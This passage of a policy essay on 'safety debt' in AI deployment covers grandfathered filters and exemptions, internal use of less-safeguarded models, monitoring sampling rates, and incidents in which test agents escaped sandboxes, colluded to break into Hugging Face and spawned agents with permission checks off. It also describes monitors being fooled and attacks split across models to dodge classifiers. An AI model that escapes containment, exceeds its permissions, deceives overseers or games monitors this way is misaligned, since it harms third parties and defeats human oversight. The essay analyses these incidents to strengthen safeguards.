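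Neither case requires one side to force the other. The department can buy from someone else, as the California judge acknowledged, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The department had also awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with both bans in place, so it had once tolerated them. But a supplier's refusal protects the public only if other suppliers refuse too. Within about two months of Hegseth's deadline, the department had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors.

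### Government testers

Governments also receive models with fewer blocks so they can study the models, as the US government did with Astra. This is much easier to justify, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities while blocks stop it from using them. The tester does not need permission to use the model in operations, and the access can end with the test.

Such tests still need containment, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5. The purpose of the access can also become unclear when the tester and the user belong to the same government. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company in April 2026, then extended access to government partners. According to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA and NASA were deploying it around the same time, while the government was still defending its ban on Anthropic in court. An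 agency that receives an unrestricted model for study may also use it for other work, and the developer could not tell if this happened on a classified network. A testing agreement should therefore name the team, the purpose and the date access ends.

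## Older models and integrations that keep older rules

Some customers have weaker safeguards only because they signed up early, not because they passed special vetting or negotiated special terms. When the supplier later added a safeguard, it applied it only to new models or new customers. Suppliers do this mainly to avoid breaking software that already works.

### How a new safeguard breaks old software

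An insurer's app might use a model to summarise accident reports and show an error if no text arrives within ten seconds. If the supplier starts holding back answers until a classifier has checked them, some summaries will arrive too late and the app will show errors, even though every report was harmless.

OpenAI delays some answers like this and, in its guide to safety checks, advises customers to add a loading spinner. It also returns an "identifier blocked" error when it has banned one of a customer's end users. A program written before that error existed may treat it as a temporary fault and keep retrying.

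Even an apparent improvement to a filter can cause trouble. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an LG Electronics engineer reported that Azure's filter had stopped blocking a request for the latest technology news, which it had previously graded, plainly by mistake, as highly violent. The engineer still wanted an explanation because LG could no longer predict which requests its product would have to handle as errors. Microsoft's published reply recommended a filter setting but did not say whether the filter had changed. LG's software was using a preview version of the interface from May 2024, which was then 20 months old.

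A change in what a model refuses can be harder to notice than an error. If the model behind a security scanner starts refusing one file in a hundred, the scanner may skip the file with the flaw and report the program as clean. A change in data terms can put a customer in breach of its own contracts, as Anthropic's storage rule threatened to do for banks and law firms.

Customers avoid unexpected changes by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model or tool. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. OpenAI warns customers with vetted access that an alias may later refer to a different model, depending on what each customer is approved to use. Pinning prevents this, but it also leaves the customer without any safeguards introduced in the next version.

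Suppliers also lose goodwill when they withdraw something people like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time to adapt. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to companies whose software calls it through the API (OpenAI, 2026). Most of those companies can keep using it until 14 January 2027, 11 months after ChatGPT users lost access.

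### What safety debt measures

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hastily written code to borrowed money. A team that skips the tidying ships sooner, but every later change takes longer until somebody cleans up the code. Programmers now call this technical debt. Wallich and Douglas extend the idea in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs.

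An old integration is like a loan, with a principal and interest. The principal is the one-off work of moving it to current safeguards, including rewriting and testing the customer's software. The interest is the supplier's continuing work to keep the old path running and recheck it whenever something around it changes. The exposure is the harm that the gap in safeguards allows in the meantime. The principal tends to grow because customers keep building on the old path.

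Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. Capabilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, most of the harm falls on third parties, and attackers or AI systems may exploit a gap deliberately. Closing a grandfathered gap usually doesn't require new science, because the supplier has already built the missing safeguard for its newer models. The other three difficulties remain. For example, an old integration that helps someone write exploits harms third parties, whereas untidy code mostly causes trouble for the team that wrote it.

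Such gaps are also easy to miss. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a review of 60 studies, identifies 31 types of technical debt in AI systems and concludes that many stay hidden and spread through connected parts. Of the 34 guidelines it collects for dealing with them, 26 concern security and only eight concern safety, so an engineer will find less advice about an old safety setting than about an old password system.

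A supplier may reasonably leave a gap open if it can stop misuse before much harm occurs. A gap is containable in this sense only if

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond.

OpenAI usually gives organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests seven days' warning before cutting off their access. Someone who needs months of help to grow a dangerous pathogen would probably lose access before finishing, but the procedure is too slow to stop someone who wants a working exploit, which may take only minutes. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual end users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, where a slow response is more likely to come in time.

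Under zero data retention (ZDR), the supplier can't detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, so a faster response doesn't help.

### Where the old rules survive

OpenAI introduced the warning and cut-off procedure with GPT-5 in August 2025 and describes it as covering GPT-5 and later models. A company that stayed on the older GPT-4.1 would apparently not face it, though OpenAI's other policies still apply. This gap will shrink as OpenAI retires older models from the standard API, with o3 scheduled for removal on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. OpenAI lists only three months' notice for the January group, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason in the schedule for the shorter notice.

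Anthropic has gaps in both blocking and data retention for older models, and they can overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests when Anthropic compared it with Fable 5 in June 2026. It is also not one of the Covered Models, for which Anthropic retains prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Customers who qualify for zero data retention (ZDR) can keep using models outside that group under their existing agreements. If a bank runs Opus 4.6 with ZDR, the model's trained refusals still apply, but no cybersecurity classifier blocks the bank's requests and Anthropic keeps no record of them.

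Microsoft openly let existing customers keep their older filters. In November 2023 it offered jailbreak detection on Azure as an option that was off by default. In July 2024 it introduced a stricter default called DefaultV2, which blocks jailbreak attempts and known protected text, such as song lyrics. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, new deployments (customers' own named installations of a model) received DefaultV2 automatically, while existing ones kept whatever filters they had.

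An Azure deployment from 2023 that nobody has edited therefore probably still lacks the jailbreak filter. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced converting such deployments since. In February 2025 it was still publishing the same notice, and a year later its support staff were answering LG's questions about the old and new defaults. Customers can also choose the old default. In *How to remove content filtering from Azure Open AI Deployment*, a Microsoft employee described switching back to it in 2025 because the new one kept flagging jailbreaks in tests that contained none.

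According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, anyone can turn the jailbreak filter off, so this gap does not give early customers a special privilege. But customers who turn it off do so deliberately, while the owner of an unchanged deployment may not know the filter exists.

Retiring the old model may not remove its old filter. Azure can replace an expired model inside an existing deployment if the customer has chosen that setting. The filter is attached to the deployment, so a new model could run behind a filter from 2023 unless Microsoft changes the filter during the upgrade.

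Microsoft says in the same guide, which covers an older version of Azure's control panel, that only "managed customers" may apply to turn off the main content filters, and that no new company can currently become one. An existing managed customer can therefore request an exemption that an otherwise identical new company cannot.

At OpenAI, by contrast, some existing customers have kept an older exemption that permits less than the new one. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model for security work, is available only to organisations that already had approval for it. They must request it by its exact name, `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed far fewer than its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which every Daybreak Red customer can use. Companies that stay with the old model still face many of the refusals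 that researchers complained about.

### Changed defaults and multiplying combinations

OpenAI's vetted access programme also has an old default that favours approved customers. Each API request can specify a Daybreak tier. With earlier models, a request that didn't specify one got the highest available tier. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies its standard refusals to such requests instead.

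The new default is safer because people are more likely to notice a forgotten setting. If a security team forgets it under the new rule, the model declines some legitimate work, and somebody fixes the program. Under the old rule, a forgotten setting gave the program reduced refusals that it might not need, and no failure revealed the mistake. A thief who copied the program's key would have received them too, even without knowing that Daybreak existed.

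OpenAI did not extend the new rule to every existing setup. Version 0.163.0 of its command-line coding tool lets users turn Daybreak on explicitly, but OpenAI says that earlier models "keep their existing Daybreak behavior" for customers who have pinned an older version of the tool. OpenAI warns that Terra does not get reduced refusals automatically, which implies that some older models do when used with older versions of the tool.

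OpenAI's November 2026 help page has a table with ten model rows and three levels of access, or 30 cells. The totals for each outcome are below.

| Outcome | Daybreak off or not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Reduced refusals | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Reduced refusals, with a further condition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No access | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the 30 cells mean "no access", which leaves 24 working combinations. Customers may have current or older client software, and either ordinary data storage or ZDR, which raises the total to 96. Many of these will behave identically, but OpenAI has to test them to confirm that. Each new general-purpose model can add as many as 12 more.

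Even this count is too low, because one row covers several earlier models and the table omits Terra. Terra's safeguards also depend on the interface. A Red customer can get reduced refusals through the newer Responses API, but the older Chat Completions API always applies standard safeguards to Terra, so the older integration has the stronger protection. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the customer selects Daybreak by using a different model name, so a developer who moves a program between platforms must also change how it requests the exemption.

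A company with 96 combinations needs to know which ones its safety claims cover, even though it doesn't need a separate safeguard for each. If OpenAI's staff tested 90 of them and found no problem, an attacker could still look for the other six.

### One debt card, filled in

Wallich and Douglas propose that organisations keep a register of safety debt made up of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to its evidence and to a decision. The register would also record how evidence weakens over time.

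Suppose a software company built an overnight code scanner on GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The company has Daybreak Blue, has enabled Daybreak for the scanner's project, and uses ZDR. The engineer who wrote the scanner pinned the model, omitted the access setting, and has since left. The details and numbers in the card are invented.

| Entry | Overnight scanner |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | Only requests that need reduced refusals get them |
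| Gap | The scanner never states a tier, so all its requests get reduced refusals |
| Evidence | In a one-week sample, 40 of 2,000 requests needed them |
| When the evidence expires | If the company changes the scanner's model, tools or Daybreak tier |
| Existing protection | Approval limited to one project; OpenAI's checks on individual requests |
| Principal | Two days to add the setting and retest the scanner |
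| Interest | Half a day of extra testing whenever the company changes the scanner |
| Exposure | A stolen key gives the thief reduced refusals in every request |
| Main uncertainty | Nobody knows how many copies of the key exist |
| Containable? | No: an exploit may take minutes, and the company reviews key use weekly |
| Decision | The head of engineering will replace the key today and add the setting by 15 January |

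The scanner has an exemption that 98% of its requests don't need. Removing it from those requests would take only two days of work. Keeping it would create as much extra work over four changes to the scanner, so removing it is easy to justify even before anyone estimates the chance of a theft.

Based on the containment test, the interim step is to replace the key. This disables any existing copies, which reduces the exposure while the engineers make the permanent repair. The company could instead review key use every day rather than every week, but a thief who needs 20 minutes would still finish before the review.

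If a card like this doesn't require a named person to make a decision by a certain date, it only records that the company knew about the gap. The company also has a reason to underestimate the exposure, because most of the harm would fall on the owners of the systems the thief attacks. OpenAI can see how many projects omit the setting, so it could check whether the lapse described on the company's card is rare or common.

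### Are older models too weak to matter?

A supplier can reply that old models need fewer safeguards because they are less capable. Anthropic relies partly on this argument when it lets the older Opus 4.8 answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers have flagged. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Fable 5 against harmful cybersecurity requests, but a weaker model that complies with such requests may still be less dangerous than a stronger one.

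The argument is sound as long as the model's abilities stay where they were when the supplier tested it, but new tools can change those abilities without any change to the model itself. If an attack needs 20 steps and an old model completes each one 90% of the time, it finishes the whole attack about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If someone then writes a program that checks each step and lets the model retry once after a failure, each step succeeds 99% of the time, assuming the second attempt is independent of the first. The whole attack then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

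Real attempts are not independent, because a model that doesn't understand a step will probably fail it twice. Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5 suggest that tools often help older models less than newer ones. File-based memory improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. Earlier Claude models also struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen.

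But an old model can be dangerous without matching a new one if it becomes good enough to attack a poorly defended target. Opus 4.7, already an older model when Anthropic disclosed its testing incidents, reached a real company's database because it had tools, internet access and no working limits. An insurer that gives its old summarising model access to email and a payment system also creates a risk that the model's launch tests didn't cover.

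Azure customers can easily give a new agent old filter settings by accident. According to Microsoft's overview of these settings, an agent inherits the settings of its underlying deployment unless the customer assigns it others. An agent built on a 2023 deployment that still has the old default therefore gets that default too. The filters may also miss the agent's tool calls, the instructions it sends to other software, unless someone has configured them to scan those calls, which was unnecessary for a chatbot that could only write text.

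An attacker can also divide the work between models. Any user may ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers are meant to stop it from writing exploits. Someone who finds a flaw that way could take it to a model like Opus 4.6, which had no such block. Even if the older model is poor at finding flaws, it might be able to exploit one described to it in detail.

An "older" model may be only a few months old. OpenAI's November table groups GPT-5.6 Sol with "earlier supported" models, although the company had rated it "High" for cybersecurity. The argument for keeping older rules is strongest for a weak model with no access to tools. In other cases, the supplier should retest the model with the best tools customers can now attach, and add safeguards if the combination would have required them at launch.

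### Ways to end old exemptions

Leaving exemptions off by default is the least disruptive method, because approved customers can still turn them on. OpenAI now does this in its Codex app and for API requests to Terra. The method limits new outdated exemptions but removes few existing ones, since it reaches a pinned program only when somebody updates it. A supplier could go further by choosing a date after which every model applies standard refusals to requests that omit the setting. Some scanners would break, but their owners could fix them by adding one line to each request.

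Expiry dates end exemptions that everyone has forgotten. Since September 2026, OpenAI has let administrators set a maximum lifetime for API keys, but the limit applies only to newly created keys. Older keys, which most need a limit, are exempt. A key that a contractor copied two years ago may work until somebody deletes it.

Expiry works best if the holder has to request a renewal, because an exemption that renews automatically every year is permanent in practice. Shorter exemptions require more paperwork, and their expiry can suddenly stop an important system, so a hospital might reasonably want a month's warning.

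A re-verification deadline, such as OpenAI's 1 October deadline for physical security keys, lets people keep an exemption if they meet a new standard. In August, The Next Web had reported that every individual Daybreak account would need a key from 1 September 2026. Existing users got an extra month, which OpenAI may have planned from the start or conceded later. During that month, they kept reduced refusals with weaker sign-in protection than new applicants needed.

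The deadline also applied only to people who had joined through the individual process, as organisations follow separate rules. Re-verification can identify an account whose owner has changed jobs, but not the overnight scanner, because the company that owns it would pass.

Anthropic attaches some rules to a model instead of to a customer. It says its policies for Covered Models "follow the model" onto every platform, so a customer can't avoid them by buying through Amazon or Google. Microsoft did something similar in August 2024 with an early trial of a new version of GPT-4o. It kept abuse monitoring on for everyone in the trial, including customers it had exempted elsewhere, and nobody could modify the default filters.

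OpenAI has applied the same principle to GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialist model. A ZDR customer that wants the model must have Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for finding patterns across requests, set up for the project. OpenAI's November instructions indicate that the system was in use with at least some customers by then, although the company had said little about it in public since August.

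Attaching rules to a particular model stops old exemptions from spreading to new models and gives customers a fair choice between accepting the new terms and staying with the old model. But it also rewards customers who stay. Banks that objected to Anthropic's storage rule could keep their old terms by not upgrading, so the rule must be paired with a measure that eventually retires older models.

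Retiring a model forces customers to move off it. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview` got much longer than that. OpenAI gave notice on 5 November 2026, the same day it added GPT-6 Cyber to the API according to its *Changelog*, and will shut the preview model down 88 days later, on 1 February 2027.

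Retiring an older model does not automatically make its customers' access stricter. OpenAI advises GPT-5.5-Cyber customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. For most, that will be GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less. A few may qualify for GPT-6 Cyber, which has tighter network rules and a better record of staying within its instructions. Moving customers to a more capable model also makes a failure of the new safeguards more harmful.

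Safety does not seem to be the main motive for most model retirements. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email posted on its developer forum, explains a group of 2026 shutdowns as a way to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Retirements can still greatly reduce safety debt, because each model OpenAI shuts down also removes that model's combinations of tiers, clients and data terms.

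Large customers sometimes get more time even then. ChatGPT's enterprise workspaces kept the GPT-5 models until 19 February 2026, six days after most of them disappeared for others, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That delay is trivial, but the API policy could allow a much longer one. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which in some cases lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date. The company does not say which safeguards would apply. A customer with enough money could keep an old model after everyone else has left it, when OpenAI has less reason to keep testing it.

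A supplier can end a privilege gradually, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning matters for safety because it can undo a model's refusals. In May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuned models until 6 January 2027, and can run existing ones until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

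The 60-day test separated customers who depended on the service from those who only still had permission to use it. A supplier could use the same test on safety exemptions. If an approved project has gone two months without a request that needed reduced refusals, removing its exemption will probably break nothing, and the owner can reapply. The supplier could then work individually with projects that use the exemption every day, giving each one a deadline, help with the migration and a current safeguard until it moves.

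## How AI developers' own staff and agents use models with fewer safeguards

A developer's own staff use each new model before any customer does, and sometimes they are its only users. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping one model internal. Anthropic describes this model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

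METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before its launch can be too late. If the company has already been using the model for weeks, a thief could have stolen it, an employee could have misused it, or an agent could have pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Testing just before launch makes more sense when the main danger is to the buyer, as with crash tests for cars.

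In 2026, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting agents use it more widely inside the company, but a review that short can't show what an agent does several days into a task. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

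### How insiders' use differs

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes three features of internal use. An internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the public version. Some employees and AI systems have privileged access to a model that outsiders cannot use. The company also uses the model for privileged applications, which are high-value tasks such as automating its own AI research.

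Suppose an engineer asks an internal agent to speed up the program that trains the company's next model. The agent may run without the classifiers that screen public use. It may also have the engineer's credentials, so it could delete other people's work even with every public safeguard on. A subtle flaw it introduces into the training program could affect a model that millions of people later use.

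In 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence on whether companies ran their internal models with incomplete safeguards, and said only that it was plausible in theory. Much of the evidence since then comes from the companies' own accounts of things that went wrong.

Some insiders can also reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without classifiers or logs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's document by the security blog ai.rud.is, lists two-person approval among Anthropic's controls on access to weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim they would stop a sophisticated insider or a government's best hackers, and says no leading developer could currently stop both.

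### METR's assessment of four developers

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

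METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete it or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

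The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR learned this partly by placing a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack its monitors while acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher succeeded with modest effort, but METR believes the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. An AI model has to do most of its difficult planning in its chain of thought, which a monitor can read, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

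METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without explanation, so METR's access does not show how well other developers monitor their agents.

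### How much internal use is monitored

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave unusually specific figures for the company's own monitoring between February and July. The monitors are AI models that read records after the event, so they can raise an alarm but cannot block anything. The website ai.rud.is lists the share of each kind of traffic the monitors checked.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
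|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from common agent software | Model's output | All |
| Other reasoning and answers that involved tools | Model's output | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involved tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second system filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

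Low sampling rates work better against long campaigns than against single mistakes, because the chance of seeing at least one harmful action grows with the number of them. A monitor that randomly samples 0.2% of actions has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 100 harmful actions, and an 86% chance with 1,000. If the agent does its damage in a single command, the chance is only 0.2%. Even when the monitor sees a harmful action, it may not recognise it without the surrounding context. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

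Anthropic did not log some employees' AI use at all. One of these employees gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these agents deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the damage.

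Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks. The forgotten instructions are a small example of safety debt in Anthropic's own systems.

Contractors can receive the same exemptions from safeguards as insiders. Anthropic hires outside firms whose workers rate its models' answers, and from May 2025 to April 2026 all of their traffic ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. That traffic came to 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people took part, vetted only by the firms that employed them, while customers who wanted the same exemption had to pass Anthropic's own vetting.

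The setting that turned off blocking also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had a newer model search the transcripts it still held. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that real help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations. Both points are reassuring about what happened, but they don't show that the control was reliable, since it was off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

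In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key that worked for Mythos Preview, among other models. They had access to the model for about two weeks, until Anthropic found out and cut them off within 90 minutes. This may be the same breach as the private forum group's, since both happened in April and involved the same restricted model.

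### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to test how well several models could break into software. It had switched off the classifiers that would have blocked the attempts. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble.

Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with one another without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained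 administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion ended.

OpenAI's public products have a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, a harness (software that controls which tools the model can use), and auto-review, which automatically checks risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company used none of these in the tests.

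OpenAI also didn't apply its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, to the agents it had told to attack software. It already used such monitors for most of its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reported that over five months they had checked tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest level.

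To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI also let some agents in the tests reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to misbehave. The tests included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. When these agents got stuck, they had a great deal of time and nobody to ask for help, whereas a customer's agent will usually run out of time or ask.

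After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing protections would have done. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and harness of a public product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise more than 100-fold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

A 100-fold reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to seven if each agent had decided independently, but these agents recruited one another and shared what they found. Seven agents might have achieved nothing, or one persistent agent might have made a discovery that drew in the rest. The experiments show that the public setup makes a model behave much better, but not how likely it would have been to prevent the break-in.

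OpenAI also found in August that its then-current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably the most important finding, because a monitor could have given that warning without blocking the tests. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these kinds of behaviour during its investigation, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

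Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. They made repairs and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

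The July agents nearly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started them, but for days nobody there knew what they were doing. They did not survive a serious effort to stop them, much as METR had predicted. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported having shut down everything that used the research model's family, but they found one more version on 29 July.

### Anthropic's incidents and their second explanation

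In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out. The usual classifiers and real-time monitoring were absent, as in OpenAI's tests. But the models had safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests, and that training was the last safeguard once containment failed.

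In one of the three cases, an internal research model stopped on its own, but only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually kept attacking, so Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

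In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Nobody had noticed for about seven months. The July search had missed some test runs with internet access, and Anthropic found them while collecting records for an investigation by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could do this search because it had kept the logs, but the delay shows that logs give little protection until someone reads them.

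Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated. It now believes that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

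Closing the open network connection fixes only one fault. A model that reasons its way into continuing also needs other safeguards, in case the next mistake is in another part of the setup.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests. ai.rud.is reports that the institute ran one exercise 122 times in late July, using several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity classifiers off, took the other two. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

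Newer models seem to do better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% is far too high for a developer to rely on the model's judgement alone.

According to Anthropic's checks, the public classifiers would have blocked all three original incidents. The "auto mode" classifiers in Anthropic's coding product, which block dangerous actions by agents, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

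That result weakens METR's argument that a misbehaving model would reveal its misbehavior in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model that writes down a plan to break the rules, but it may miss the violation if it accepts the model's written claim to be following them. Checking actions and network traffic as well provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a connection to a company outside the exercise.

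### New monitoring rules

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during reinforcement learning and testing for any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all internal use with tools, including everyday work.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

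Under the second limit, a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show that it is harmless. This reverses the default from June, when the suspicious run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some valid experiments, since staff may not be able to clear a complicated alert in half an hour.

If both steps take their full time, a harmful run could continue for an hour. That would have been quick enough to help at Hugging Face, where the warning would have come more than a day early, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5's malicious package, which was online for only about an hour. OpenAI is working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

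Anthropic's new control for tests uses a classifier to check whether a model is trying to escape its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the control blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's checks, its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour seen in the incidents. A false alarm ends one test run, which is a small loss when a company runs the same exercise thousands of times.

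Training is harder to monitor this way because a model penalised by a monitor during reinforcement learning may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this. At the end of August, some of its high-risk training tasks were still on hold until staff could review them or a better version was ready.

Anthropic has also extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its strongest models, so the earlier sampling rates are probably out of date. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers. It concluded that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

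### Which safeguards a capability test has to lift

Developers have a good reason to switch off blocks for tests, because blocks hide what a model can do. That reason applies more to some safeguards than to others. The table's second column is a judgement of how much each safeguard would distort a cybersecurity test.

| Safeguard | Would it distort the result? | OpenAI's July tests | Anthropic's three incidents |
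|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Yes, by preventing attempts | Off | Off |
| Instructions on which systems are off limits | Little, if they allow every legitimate method | General research instructions instead | No limits on where to look |
| Review of risky actions | Somewhat, unless the reviewer knows what the exercise allows | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Hardly, unless it stops a valid run | No chain-of-thought monitoring | No real-time monitoring |
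| Isolation from the internet | No, unless the exercise needs access | Agents got around it | Connected by mistake |

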